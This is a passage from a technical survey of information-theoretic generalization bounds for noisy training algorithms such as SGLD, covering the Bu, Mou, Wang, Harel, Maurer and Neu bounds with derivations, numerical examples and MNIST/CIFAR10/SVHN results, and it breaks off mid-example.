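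The individual-sample bound of Bu and colleagues counts an example only at the steps that use it, which might seem to remove the problem. Take an example $Z_i$ and assume that all the other examples and the minibatch order are known. At a step that uses $Z_i$, the unknown part of the gradient step is at most $\eta L/b$ long, so the step reveals at most $\beta\eta L^2/(4b^2)$ nats about $Z_i$. Over $K$ passes this happens $K$ times, and the bound becomes

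$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{RL}{b}\sqrt{\frac{\beta\eta K}{2}}=\frac{RL}{b}\sqrt{\frac{\beta\eta K}{2}}.$$

This bound is smaller than the summed bound by a factor of $\sqrt b$, or 0.1 instead of 1 after 20 passes at $\beta=40$. But it does not shrink with more data, because it averages over the $n$ examples and each contributes the same constant. Negrea and colleagues' incoherence bound scales the same way if the variance of the gradients stays constant. A version of the Xu–Raginsky inequality without the square root would not help, because the information per example, $I/n$, is also constant.

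*Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which also introduced the gradient-norm bound, shows how to remove this constant when the noise is large. The paper compares training on two samples that differ in one example, where each step uses one randomly drawn example. An observer who knows the order of the draws can look at exactly the steps that used the changed example, while an observer who doesn't knows only that each step used it with probability $1/n$.

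How much this uncertainty helps depends on the noise. If the noise is large enough to blur the steps that the two versions of the example would cause, a $1/n$ chance of a different step changes the distribution of the weights very little. Mou and colleagues measure the change by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. A simple argument lets it grow by an amount of order $1/n$ per step, which leads to the same scaling as the summed bound. Their sharper argument reduces this to order $1/n^2$ and gives a bound on the gap of order

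$$\frac Ln\sqrt{\beta\tau}.$$

After one pass with constant steps, this is of order $L\sqrt{\beta\eta/n}$, which vanishes as $n$ grows. At $\beta=0.1$ and $n=50{,}000$, with gradients clipped at 10 and steps of 0.01, it is about 0.003, while the summed bound is 0.11. So for heavy noise and a single pass, the summed bound fails to vanish because of how it is proved, not because of SGLD itself.

The sharper argument requires steps no larger than $\log2/(\beta L^2)$, where $L$ now bounds the difference between two examples' gradients. With clipping at 10, this difference can reach 20, so steps of 0.01 require $\beta$ to be below 0.17. For larger steps, Mou and colleagues use an estimate of order $1/n$ per step, which sums to a constant over a pass of $n$ steps. Their bound still grows like $\sqrt T$ on a fixed sample, and it stops shrinking with $n$ if $\beta$ is proportional to $n$.

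### The whole path and the last weights

SGLD returns only the last weights, but the proof bounds the information in the whole path of weights. Futami and Fujisawa attribute the bound's dependence on training time to this step. They write that treating all the weights together makes the bound on the information "inevitably linear in T".

The noisy averaging algorithm shows how much this step can loosen the bound. With steps and noise of equal size ($\alpha=\sigma=0.1$), the last weight contains 0.35 nats about the entire sample, while the path contains 0.35 nats per example. For a loss capped at 1, the Xu–Raginsky bound computed from the information in the last weight is 0.0019 at $n=50{,}000$ and vanishes as $n$ grows. If the bound is computed from the information in the path, it stays at 0.42 as $n$ grows.

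The difference comes from older examples. The path shows the weight immediately before and after each update, so it reveals 0.35 nats about every example, however long ago the algorithm used it. In the last weight, later updates have shrunk the example's influence and later noise has covered it:

| Age of the example | Information in the path, in nats | Information in the last weight, in nats |
|---|---|---|
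| Most recent | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 10 steps older | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| 50 steps older | 0.35 | 0.000001 |

Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, build their bounds on this effect. They took the idea from privacy researchers, who had found that noisy training protects examples used early better than those used late. They also point out that the CMI bound for Langevin dynamics shows the opposite pattern, with early steps contributing most. The two patterns are compatible. Someone who observes the whole path learns most from the early steps, because later ones repeat what is already clear. If only the final weights are visible, the recent steps are the most informative.

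This repetition is a separate source of slack. If the averaging algorithm makes $K$ passes in a fixed order, the path provides $K$ noisy readings of each example, which together contain

$$\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{K\alpha^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats about it. For $K=20$ this is 1.5 nats. Adding up the limits for the individual steps gives 6.9 nats, because the sum treats the twentieth reading as if it were as informative as the first. Futami and Fujisawa's "inevitably" therefore fits the sum of the one-step limits better than the path itself. In this example, repeated counting explains why the bound grows so fast with the number of passes, and the use of the path explains why it fails to shrink with more data.

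### When a constant bound is correct

The final weights sometimes retain information about early examples. A network that fits random labels has stored information about each of them, and its generalization gap is large, so a large bound is correct. Harel and colleagues use random labels to argue that a bound which does not grow with time requires regularization or some other constraint. Without such a constraint, a sufficiently expressive model is likely to fit the labels eventually, and no valid bound can then remain small.

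The summed bound contains no term for the data, and Wang, Gao and Calmon note that the Lipschitz constant is the same for true and corrupted labels. The bound therefore has the same value for both when step sizes, noise and training time are equal, a weakness it shares with parameter counting.

Mou and colleagues thought a bound that grows with training time could be small for real labels and large for random ones, because SGD takes longer to fit random labels. But Zhang and colleagues found that random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. If that factor were four, the summed bound would only double, whereas the generalization gap in their experiment rose from 14 to 90 points. The bound also keeps growing if training continues after the network has fitted the real labels, whether or not the gap changes.

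Wang, Gao and Calmon replace the Lipschitz constant with the measured variance of the gradients, which better separates networks trained on true labels from networks trained on corrupted ones. Their bounds are lower for true labels. They acknowledge that the bounds may be vacuous, but report that the values correlate strongly with the generalization gap.

The case of $\beta$ proportional to $n$ also has both a justified and an unjustified version. Consider a lookup table with a separate yes-or-no answer for every possible input, so many that the same input practically never appears twice, and let the labels be random. The Gibbs algorithm with a uniform base distribution sets each answer independently. For a training input, the correct answer is $e^{\beta/n}$ times as likely as the wrong one, so the expected training error is

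$$\frac1{1+e^{\beta/n}}.$$

At $\beta=n$ the training error is 27% and the error on new inputs is 50%, so the gap is 23 percentage points at every sample size. No bound that depends only on $\beta/n$ and covers this problem can vanish. The bound of Harel and colleagues, which does not grow with training time, also stays constant when $\beta$ is proportional to $n$.

Now use the same temperature to estimate the mean of one-dimensional Gaussian data with variance 1, with loss $(w-z)^2$ and a flat base density. The Gibbs algorithm returns the sample mean plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/(2\beta)$, so

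$$I(W;S)=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{2\beta}{n}\right).$$

For the mean at $\beta=n$, the weight contains 0.55 nats of information about the whole sample, regardless of sample size, and the true generalization gap is $2/n$. Using 100 times as much data makes this gap 100 times smaller but leaves the lookup table's gap unchanged. A constant bound is therefore unavoidable for the lookup table, but it overestimates the gap for the mean by a factor proportional to $n$.

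## Bounds that do not grow with training time

The summed bound grows like $\sqrt T$ because it adds a positive term for every step. To get a bound that stays finite however long training lasts, one has to prove either that the weights lose information about examples used long ago or that the total information in them is bounded.

### Waiting for the Gibbs distribution

The oldest approach ignores the path and looks at where it leads. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of SGLD's weights approaches the Gibbs distribution, whose generalization gap is at most $\beta/(2n)$ for a loss between 0 and 1. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bounded the distance between the two distributions and combined it with a bound for the Gibbs distribution. A simple version of the argument uses KL divergence. Let $p_\tau$ be the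 distribution of the weights after training time $\tau$ on a given sample, and $G$ the Gibbs distribution for that sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much an average can differ between two distributions, gives

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{\beta}{2n}+\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E\,D(p_\tau\,\|\,G)}.$$

Longer training now lowers the bound by shrinking its last term, but this can be slow. In continuous time, Maurer and colleagues show that $D(p_\tau\|G)$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha\tau/\beta}$. The log-Sobolev constant $\alpha$ depends on the shape of the Gibbs density and is large for a single valley but tiny when high barriers separate several valleys. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian base density of standard deviation 5, a standard argument guarantees only $\alpha\ge e^{-\beta}/25$. At $\beta=40$, the divergence might then need a training time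 of $10^{20}$ to fall by a factor of $e$, or $10^{22}$ steps of size 0.01.

That guarantee is pessimistic, but convergence can be slow. Langevin dynamics takes time of order $e^{\beta\Delta}$ to cross a barrier that raises the training loss by $\Delta$. At $\beta=1{,}000$, crossing a barrier of 0.1 takes time of order $e^{100}$. Harel and colleagues point out that the 2017 analysis applies only at very large times and depends exponentially on the number of weights.

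Real training also takes steps of finite size, which slightly changes the limiting distribution. The known bound on this change is proportional to the step size and the number of weights. Maurer and colleagues calculated that for their smallest network, with 392,500 weights, a useful guarantee would require steps of about $10^{-7}$, even with favorable values for the other constants. Their experiments used steps of 0.01 and 0.005.

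A small generalization gap at the start and end of training doesn't guarantee a small gap in between. Harel and colleagues construct a process whose initial and limiting distributions are both independent of the data, but whose generalization gap after one step does not shrink as the sample size grows. Any bound that holds throughout training must exclude such processes.

### Later noise covers earlier steps

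SGLD can begin to lose information about a training example long before the weights reach the Gibbs distribution. In *Analyzing the Generalization Capability of SGLD Using Properties of Gaussian Channels*, Wang, Huang and colleagues calculate how much of that information remains after each later step. They study a single pass through the data, so the algorithm uses each example at most once. Each gradient has norm at most $L$, and the algorithm projects the weights onto a region of diameter $D$ after every step.

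Take two runs that have reached different weights. After their next gradient steps they are at most $D+2\eta L$ apart, and each then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two Gaussian distributions whose centers are a distance $a$ apart share a fraction $2\bar\Phi(a/2\sigma)$ of their mass, where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. With at least that probability, one can treat the new weights as the same draw for both runs, and the step has erased the difference between them. The fraction of information that survives a step is therefore at most

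$$q=1-2\bar\Phi\left(\frac{D+2\eta L}{2\sigma}\right).$$

A theorem about information passing through noisy channels extends this limit from individual runs to mutual information. For the example $Z_t$ that the algorithm uses at step $t$,

$$I(W_T;Z_t)\le q^{\,T-t}\,I(W_t;Z_t).$$

The rest follows from the individual-sample bound. At the step that uses an example, the weights gain at most $\eta^2L^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats about it. After a full pass with one example per step,

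$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{R\eta L}{\sigma}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n q^{(n-t)/2}\le\frac1n\cdot\frac{R\eta L}{\sigma(1-\sqrt q)}.$$

Without the decay factor, all $n$ terms equal 1 and the bound is $R\eta L/\sigma$ at every sample size. The decay factor keeps the sum of the terms below a fixed number, so their average falls like $1/n$. As in the noisy averaging algorithm, only recent examples still have much effect on the output.

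For realistic problems, however, $q$ is very close to 1. For a single weight confined to an interval of length 1, with $\sigma=0.1$ and very small gradient steps, $1-q$ is about $6\times10^{-7}$, and the bound on the information about an example takes 1.2 million steps to halve. With 100 such weights, the region containing them has diameter 10, and $1-q$ is about $10^{-545}$. The theorem proves that the bound eventually vanishes but gives no usable value for a neural network.

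Part of the problem is that the proof multiplies a separate worst case for each step. In the one-weight example, the noise from 100 steps adds up to a standard deviation of 1. If the gradients were zero, the distributions of two runs that started at opposite ends of the interval would overlap by 62% after those steps, but the product of 100 single-step factors guarantees an overlap of only 0.006%. Adding up the noise is not valid in general, though, because gradients can pull two runs into different valleys of the loss.

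Wang, Gao and Calmon extend the decay factor to other types of noise. For bounded losses, they also replace mutual information with total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. This version covers uniform noise, for which the mutual information bound can be infinite. If the weights are not confined to a bounded region, the bounds still hold but lose the decay factor.

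A bound without a decay factor can also level off in practice. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 5,000 MNIST images, with up to 75% of the labels corrupted, until the networks fitted every training label. Their bound adds up the measured variance of the gradients, so it stopped growing once training converged and the gradients hardly varied. The bound was still vacuous, and it levels off only if the noise is too weak to keep disturbing the weights.

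### Weight decay and dissipative losses

Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at a rate $\lambda$, is another source of forgetting. Suppose each unit of training time adds at most $a$ nats and removes a fraction $\lambda$ of what is already there. The total can then never exceed $a/\lambda$, because at that level the losses match the gains. In this way, Mou and colleagues obtain a bound for regularized training in which the contribution of early steps decays with time. Training time $\tau$ gives way to roughly $1/\lambda$, and the bound is of order

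$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,g^2}{\lambda n}},$$

where $g^2$ is a typical squared gradient norm. With $\lambda=0.01$, the bound stops growing at a training time of about 100. That is already the length of the earlier numerical example, so weight decay of this strength would keep its bound of 35 from growing much further but would not lower it.

Farghly and Rebeschini replace the dependence on gradient norms with two conditions on the loss. It must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and dissipative, meaning that for some positive $m$ and $c$,

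$$\langle w,\nabla_w\ell(w,z)\rangle\ge m\|w\|^2-c\quad\text{for all }w\text{ and }z.$$

Farghly and Rebeschini study the case where gradient descent always pulls the weights back inwards when they are far from the origin. They compare training on two samples of $n$ examples that differ in one example. This difference drives the two weight distributions apart, while the inward pull and the noise bring them together again. The distance between the distributions therefore stays below a limit that doesn't depend on training time, and the resulting bound on the generalization gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

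Futami and Fujisawa obtain the same rate by tracking how a KL divergence changes over time. Their bound remains finite as the step size goes to zero and does not require smaller steps for larger samples. If the evaluation loss is the same as the training loss, they can also drop the sub-Gaussian condition.

Dissipativity is easy to satisfy. Any $L$-Lipschitz loss becomes dissipative with weight decay, because

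$$\langle w,\nabla\ell+\lambda w\rangle\ge\lambda\|w\|^2-L\|w\|\ge\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2-\frac{L^2}{2\lambda}.$$

But this only forces the weights inwards when they are more than $L/\lambda$ from the origin. With $L=10$ and $\lambda=0.01$, that distance is 1,000, and the loss can have any number of separate valleys within it. Forgetting then depends again on crossing the barriers between valleys, and the constants can grow exponentially with $\beta$. In Harel and colleagues' comparison, which uses one loss for training and another for evaluation, Futami and Fujisawa's bound contains the factor $e^{8\beta C}$, where $C$ bounds the size of the loss. With $C=1$, this factor is about 25 at $\beta=0.4$, 3,000 at $\beta=1$ and $5\times10^{34}$ at $\beta=10$. The factor is still moderate at $\beta=0.4$, but the noise there prevents almost all learning.

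### A ceiling from the second law of thermodynamics

Harel and colleagues avoid these constants. Their proof requires only that the KL divergence from the distribution of the weights to a stationary distribution never increases, so it doesn't depend on how fast the weights approach stationarity.

They consider Langevin dynamics in continuous time, with weight decay. Let $P$ be the distribution of the initial weights, chosen without looking at the data. If the weight decay matches $P$, the Gibbs distribution

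$$G(w)=\frac{P(w)\,e^{-\beta L_S(w)}}{Z}$$

is stationary: weights that start with distribution $G$ keep it. The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The first step is to show that $D(p_\tau\|G)$ never increases. Suppose one set of weights starts from $p_\tau$ and another from $G$, and both move by the same random rule, which leaves $G$ unchanged. Each set then has a pair of positions, one before the move and one after. Because the rule is the same for both sets, the KL divergence between the distributions of these pairs equals the divergence before the move. Discarding the earlier positions cannot increase it, so the divergence after the move is no larger than the divergence before. When $G$ is uniform, this means that entropy never decreases, which is why Harel and colleagues call the result a generalized second law of thermodynamics.

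The definition of $G$ also gives two identities:

$$D(p_\tau\|P)=D(p_\tau\|G)-\beta\,\mathbb E_{p_\tau}[L_S]-\log Z,\qquad D(P\|G)=\beta\,\mathbb E_P[L_S]+\log Z.$$

Training starts from $P$, so $D(p_\tau\|G)\le D(P\|G)$. Substituting this into the first identity cancels $\log Z$, which is usually impossible to calculate, and leaves

$$D(p_\tau\|P)\le\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L_S(W_0)]-\mathbb E[L_S(W_\tau)]\big).$$

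Because $P$ does not depend on the data, the average of the left side over samples is at least $I(W_\tau;S)$. The mutual information is therefore at most $\beta$ times the average fall in the training loss since the start. This bound does not depend explicitly on training time, so training for longer at the same low loss does not increase it.

Harel and colleagues drop the final training loss and insert the result into a PAC-Bayesian inequality. For an evaluation loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, the gap averaged over the training noise is at most

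$$\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb E[L_S(W_0)]+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The number of weights, the gradient norms and the training time do not appear in the bound. With two classes and the logistic loss, a network whose outputs start near zero has an initial loss of about $\log2\approx0.69$. At $\beta=n=50{,}000$ the bound is 0.59, compared with 35 for the summed bound in the earlier example. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires $\beta$ of about 1,400, whereas the summed bound required $\beta=0.4$.

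The proof of the inequality requires a free parameter to be fixed before seeing the sample, but Harel and colleagues set it to its best value, which generally depends on the sample. The standard form, which Maurer and colleagues use, fixes this by replacing $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. This adds about 6 nats at $n=60{,}000$, which is negligible when $\beta$ is in the thousands.

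When the training error is close to zero, a sharper PAC-Bayesian inequality gives a bound of order $\beta/n$ instead of $\sqrt{\beta/n}$. A version for a single training run replaces the average initial loss with the largest possible one, which is infinite for the logistic loss if the initial weights are Gaussian. Each guarantee applies only at a time fixed in advance. To choose among $T$ saved versions of the weights after seeing how they perform, one can apply the single-run guarantee to all of them at once, which adds $\log T$ nats.

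### What the ceiling requires

The general theorem covers any process that has a suitable stationary distribution and whose random update rule stays the same over time and depends only on the current weights. SGLD with a constant step size can have such a rule, but its stationary distribution is usually unknown. That distribution is not exactly the Gibbs distribution, and bounds on the difference again depend on the number of weights and the smoothness of the loss. Harel and colleagues suggest adding a Metropolis test, which accepts or rejects each proposed step so that the Gibbs distribution is exactly stationary.

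The regularization must also match the initial weights. If these are Gaussian with variance $s^2$, the weight decay rate must be $1/(\beta s^2)$. For a layer of width 1,000 with the usual variance of $1/1{,}000$, the rate is 0.02 at $\beta=50{,}000$. The weights can instead start uniformly distributed in a box and bounce off its walls. Harel and colleagues report that their weight decay had no significant effect over practical training times. They also prove that networks confined to such a box can still fit arbitrary labels on $m$ points with a number of weights proportional to $m$, so the box alone does not explain the bound.

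A mismatch is expensive in a large network. If the initial variance is $r$ times the variance that the weight decay implies, the ceiling rises by

$$\frac d2\,(r-1-\log r)$$

nats. For $r=1/2$ this is only 0.097 nats per weight, but that comes to 159,000 nats for a network with 1.65 million weights. With 50,000 examples, the mismatch alone would push the bound to 1.26. If only one layer is mismatched, only its weights count.

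The bound vanishes only if $\beta$ grows more slowly than $n$, and the lookup table showed that no bound depending only on $\beta/n$ can avoid this. Harel and colleagues' formulas suggest that low noise would raise the bound less if the amount of noise depended on the current loss. If the noise variance is proportional to $L_S(w)+a$, for some small $a$, then $(\beta+1)\log(1+L_S/a)$ replaces $\beta L_S$ in the ceiling. With $a=0.01$ and an initial loss of 0.69, the noise near zero loss is as weak as constant noise at an inverse temperature of $100\beta$. That term would be about $69\beta$ nats with constant noise at that level, but it is about $4.2\beta$ with the variable noise. Harel and colleagues did not report training networks this way.

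### Networks trained under the ceiling

To find out how much noise networks tolerate, Harel and colleagues trained them with SGLD on two-class tasks, which they made by splitting the ten classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers) into two groups of five. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had four hidden layers and about 365,000 weights, and the SVHN network was convolutional. Each cell below gives the training error, the test error and the bound on the gap between them, in percent.

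| $\beta/n$ | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | | | 7.5 / 10.3 / 5.9 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 / 11.6 / 10.5 | 10.0 / 10.9 / 11.7 | 4.4 / 6.7 / 10.2 |
| 0.15 | 5.0 / 4.9 / 23.4 | 7.7 / 8.0 / 26.1 | 2.5 / 4.5 / 22.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 / 3.6 / 38.1 | 6.4 / 7.2 / 42.7 | 1.8 / 3.7 / 37.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 / 2.8 / 60.3 | 5.3 / 6.8 / 67.5 | 1.2 / 3.4 / 58.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 / 2.6 / 85.3 | 4.3 / 6.7 / 95.4 | 0.9 / 3.7 / 83.3 |

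Adding the bound to the training error gives an upper limit on the test error. Guessing gives an error of 50%, so the bound is informative when this limit is below 50%, as it is in every row up to $\beta=0.4n$. On MNIST at $\beta=0.03n$, the limit is 21% and the actual test error is 11.6%. The best limit for SVHN, 13.4%, comes from the noisiest run, whose test error was 10.3%. At $\beta=0.15n$ the networks were considerably better, but the limits were worse. The actual gaps between training and test error were at most 3 percentage points, so at moderate noise the bounds are more than ten times too large.

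Adding noise at $\beta=0.4n$ raised the test error less than one might expect, from 2.3% to 3.6% on MNIST and from 6.8% to 7.2% on Fashion-MNIST. All the runs used minibatches and steps of 0.01, so the continuous-time theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The table shows the formula's values at noise levels at which networks can still be accurate, but those values are not guaranteed bounds for these particular networks.

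A fourth task used 70-bit strings labeled by the parity of three hidden positions. The networks overfitted when $\beta$ was at least $n^2$ and generalized better at values between $1.5n$ and $12n$. Harel and colleagues report several informative bounds on this task too. If the initial loss was at least 0.69, those bounds must come from runs with more noise than at $\beta=1.5n$, where the formula already gives 0.72.

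Harel and colleagues' condition for linear regression, $d\ll\beta\ll n$, comes from a calculation of what the noise costs. The calculation assumes Gaussian inputs, labels with noise of variance $v$, and dynamics that have reached their stationary distribution. In this range, the training and population losses are approximately

$$\frac v2\left(1-\frac dn\right)+\frac d{2\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac v2+\frac{vd}{2n}+\frac d{2\beta}.$$

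The added noise raises the population loss by $d/(2\beta)$. Harel and colleagues regard this as harmless here because it is small compared with $v/2$, the loss that no model can avoid. But when $\beta\ll n$, it is much larger than $vd/(2n)$, the loss added by learning from a finite sample, unless $v$ is large. With $d=100$, $n=10{,}000$, $\beta=1{,}000$ and $v=1$, the noise adds 0.05 and the finite sample adds 0.005. The bound vanishes in this range, but the model learns from new data more slowly than plain least squares. For some high-dimensional convex problems, there are proofs that no choice of noise works.

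### Low temperatures and the area under a curve

When the inverse temperature $\beta$ is much larger than $n$, Harel and colleagues' bound is vacuous for both real and random labels. Maurer and colleagues measure the training loss at every temperature as they lower the temperature, and the bound they obtain can still differ between real and random labels.

Let $\bar L(\gamma)$ be the average training loss under the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature $\gamma$. The derivative of $-\log Z$ with respect to $\gamma$ is exactly $\bar L(\gamma)$, so $-\log Z$ at $\beta$ is the area under this curve from 0 to $\beta$. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

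$$D(G\,\|\,P)=\int_0^\beta\big(\bar L(\gamma)-\bar L(\beta)\big)\,d\gamma.$$

The information is thus the area between the curve and its final height. Harel and colleagues bound this area above by that of a rectangle with height $\bar L(0)$ and width $\beta$. If the loss drops quickly while the noise is still strong, the area under consideration is far smaller than the rectangle's.

The lookup table with random labels shows how sharp this can be. As $\beta$ grows, the area approaches $n\log2$ while the rectangle grows without limit. The training error goes to zero, and the sharpest PAC-Bayesian inequality then requires

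$$-\log(1-\text{population error})\le\log2+\frac{\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}n.$$

Apart from the small last term, this limits the population error to 1/2, which is the correct value.

Real labels give a much smaller area. The curve $0.5/(1+\gamma/250)$ matches the training errors that Maurer and colleagues report for MNIST up to $\beta=1{,}000$. If the training loss followed this curve to $\beta=64{,}000$, the area would be about 570 nats, or 0.07 nats for each of the 8,000 examples, compared with 4 for the rectangle.

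The area still grows without limit if the data determine continuous weights ever more precisely as $\beta$ increases. In linear regression the noise adds $d/(2\gamma)$ to the loss, so the area grows like $\frac d2\log\beta$. Each tenfold increase in $\beta$ adds 1.15 nats per weight, and as the noise goes to zero the information becomes infinite, as it is for plain SGD.

For training that has not yet reached the Gibbs distribution, Maurer and colleagues combine the area with the rectangle:

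$$D(p_\tau\|P)\le\kappa_\tau\,\beta\,\bar L(0)+(1-\kappa_\tau)\int_0^\beta\bar L(\gamma)\,d\gamma,\qquad \kappa_\tau=\frac{D(p_\tau\|G)}{D(P\|G)}.$$

At the start $\kappa_\tau=1$, and the limit is the rectangle. If the process converges, $\kappa_\tau$ falls towards 0 and only the area remains. The improvement therefore depends on convergence, which can be exponentially slow.

### True and random labels at the same temperature

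Maurer and colleagues tested the method on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR10, the latter separating animals from vehicles. They ran SGLD at nine inverse temperatures $\beta$ from 0 to 64,000, on 8,000 examples with either true or random labels. The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers and, for MNIST, about 1.8 million weights. At $\beta=64{,}000$ the networks fitted random labels with a training error of about 10% or less, and the computed bound was above 50%, as it should be. With true labels on MNIST, the test error was 5.0% and the bound was 8.6%. On CIFAR10, the test error was 17.2% and the bound was 22.7%.

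These numbers are not rigorous, because nobody can guarantee how close the runs came to the Gibbs distribution. Maurer and colleagues instead calibrated the bounds on random labels, where the true error is known to be 50%. They found the smallest factor by which they could multiply the area for random labels while keeping the bound at or above 50% at every temperature, then multiplied the area for true labels by the same factor. This assumes that the approximation errors affect both areas in the same proportion and that the PAC-Bayesian inequality is tight for random labels.

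The reported factors were all below 1, so the calibration always made the bound smaller. The factor was 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR10 for the two-layer networks, but 0.08 for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. With that factor, LeNet-5's MNIST bound was 3.8% and its test error 3.2%. This is the closest match between bound and test error, but it has the weakest support because LeNet-5 fitted the random labels relatively poorly. If the training error is already high, a small area is enough to bring the bound up to 50%, even if the weights contain much more information.

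The ordering of the networks is better evidence for the idea behind the method. Maurer and colleagues compared three architectures on each data set. The networks had the same order by their bounds at $\beta=1{,}000$, where the noise was still strong, as by their test errors at $\beta=64{,}000$. On MNIST, the bounds were 8.9%, 17.7% and 23.5%, and the corresponding test errors were 3.2%, 5.0% and 5.5%.

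On the full ten-digit MNIST task, the calibrated bounds were looser. A fully connected network had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 24.7%, and a convolutional one had 1.8% and 20.3%. Maurer and colleagues compare these results with those for networks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained to minimize a PAC-Bayesian bound. The lowest PAC-Bayesian bounds were 31.6% and 21.7%, with test errors of 9.2% and 5.1%. Those bounds do not depend on calibration against random labels, so the lower calibrated values are not directly comparable to them as guarantees.

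## Noise that exists only in the proof

The finite bounds in the last four sections need an algorithm that adds noise, but most people train neural networks with plain SGD. Neu and colleagues leave SGD unchanged and add the noise only in the proof. Alongside the real weights $W_t$ they define a second path, which takes the same steps and adds Gaussian noise after each one:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta_tg_t,\qquad \tilde W_t=\tilde W_{t-1}-\eta_tg_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_t^2I_d).$$

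The surrogate path starts at the same point as the SGD path, but it is never computed and serves only to derive the bound. Its gradients are evaluated at the SGD weights, so the noise accumulates without affecting later gradients. After $t$ steps, the two paths differ by $N_t=\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_t$. In SGLD, by contrast, each gradient is evaluated at the noisy weights.

For example, the sample mean of Gaussian data with variance 1 has infinite mutual information with the sample. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the mean in the proof reduces the information to $\frac12\log(1+\frac1{ns^2})$, or about $\frac1{2ns^2}$ nats if $s$ is much larger than $1/\sqrt n$. With the loss $(w-z)^2$, the noise raises the expected loss on training examples and new examples by the same amount, $s^2$, so the expected gap between them does not change.

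The noise does make the loss vary more between examples. Take the true mean as zero and ignore the part of the loss that depends only on $z$, which cannot affect the gap. The rest then has a standard deviation of about $2s$. If we use this average variation for $R$, in the spirit of Bu and colleagues' relaxed condition, the Xu–Raginsky bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2s)^2}{n}\cdot\frac1{2ns^2}}=\frac2n,$$

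which is the true gap.

### The three parts of the bound

In a neural network, noise usually changes the training loss and the population loss by different amounts, and there is no formula for the information in the noisy weights. Neu and colleagues bound the gap with three quantities:

- The gradient variance $V_t=\mathbb E\|g_t-\nabla L_\mu(W_{t-1})\|^2$ measures how far the minibatch gradient is from the population gradient.
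- The gradient sensitivity $\Gamma_t=\mathbb E\|\nabla L_\mu(W_{t-1}+N_{t-1})-\nabla L_\mu(W_{t-1})\|^2$ measures how much the accumulated noise would change the population gradient.
- The loss changes $D_S$ and $D_\mu$ are the average increases in training loss and population loss when $N_T$ perturbs the final weights.

Their theorem holds for any noise levels fixed in advance:

$$|\text{gap}|\le|D_\mu-D_S|+\frac{2R}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T(V_t+\Gamma_t)\Big(\frac{\eta_t}{\sigma_t}\Big)^2}.$$

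The derivation first replaces the real final weights $W_T$ with the noisy weights $\tilde W_T$. The gap of $W_T$ equals the gap of $\tilde W_T$ plus $D_S-D_\mu$, which gives the first term of the bound. The Xu–Raginsky theorem then bounds the gap of $\tilde W_T$, and the chain rule splits the information in the noisy path into one term per step, as it does for SGLD.

At each step, the proof has to predict the next noisy weights from the earlier ones without using the sample. Someone who sees only the noisy path does not know $W_{t-1}$, the point at which SGD computed its gradient. A natural prediction is the population gradient at $\tilde W_{t-1}$ instead. Given the gradient, the actual and predicted next weights are Gaussian with the same variance, so the information gained in the step is at most

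$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb E\|g_t-\nabla L_\mu(\tilde W_{t-1})\|^2\le\frac{\eta_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,(V_t+\Gamma_t).$$

The inequality goes from $g_t$ to the population gradient at the real weights, and then to the population gradient at the noisy weights. This version of the argument comes from Partohaghighi and would allow a factor of $\sqrt2\,R$ in the theorem instead of $2R$. Neu and colleagues instead compare the run with a second SGD run on an independent sample, and the second run's randomness doubles the information bound.

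During the first pass through the data, $V_t$ is the ordinary variance of a minibatch gradient. In later passes it is harder to interpret, because the weights already depend on the examples in the minibatch. Once a network fits its training data, $g_t$ is close to zero and $V_t$ is roughly the squared length of the population gradient, which one can estimate only from new data.

Unlike SGLD's noise, the virtual noise does not affect training and needs no tuning. The theorem holds for every sequence $\sigma_t$, so one can always choose the sequence that gives the smallest bound. The theorem also requires the step sizes to be fixed without looking at the data.

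### Choosing the noise level

More noise hides the gradients better but moves the final weights further. The balance is easiest to see in a single pass with constant $\eta$, $\sigma$ and minibatch size $b$. Suppose that a single example's gradient has variance at most $v$ and changes by at most $\mu\|u\|$ when the weights move by $u$ (this $\mu$ is a number, unrelated to the data distribution). Then $\Gamma_t\le\mu^2d\sigma^2t$, each loss change is at most $\mu d\sigma^2T/2$, and with $\tau=\eta T$ the theorem gives

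$$|\text{gap}|\le\frac{2R\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Tv}{nb}}+\sqrt2\,R\mu\tau\sqrt{\frac dn}+\mu dT\sigma^2.$$

The noise level cancels in the middle term because more noise disturbs the gradients more but hides them better in the same proportion. The CIFAR10 network provides an example, with 1.65 million weights, $n=50{,}000$, minibatches of 100, 500 steps of size 0.01, $R=1/2$, $v=100$ and $\mu=1$.

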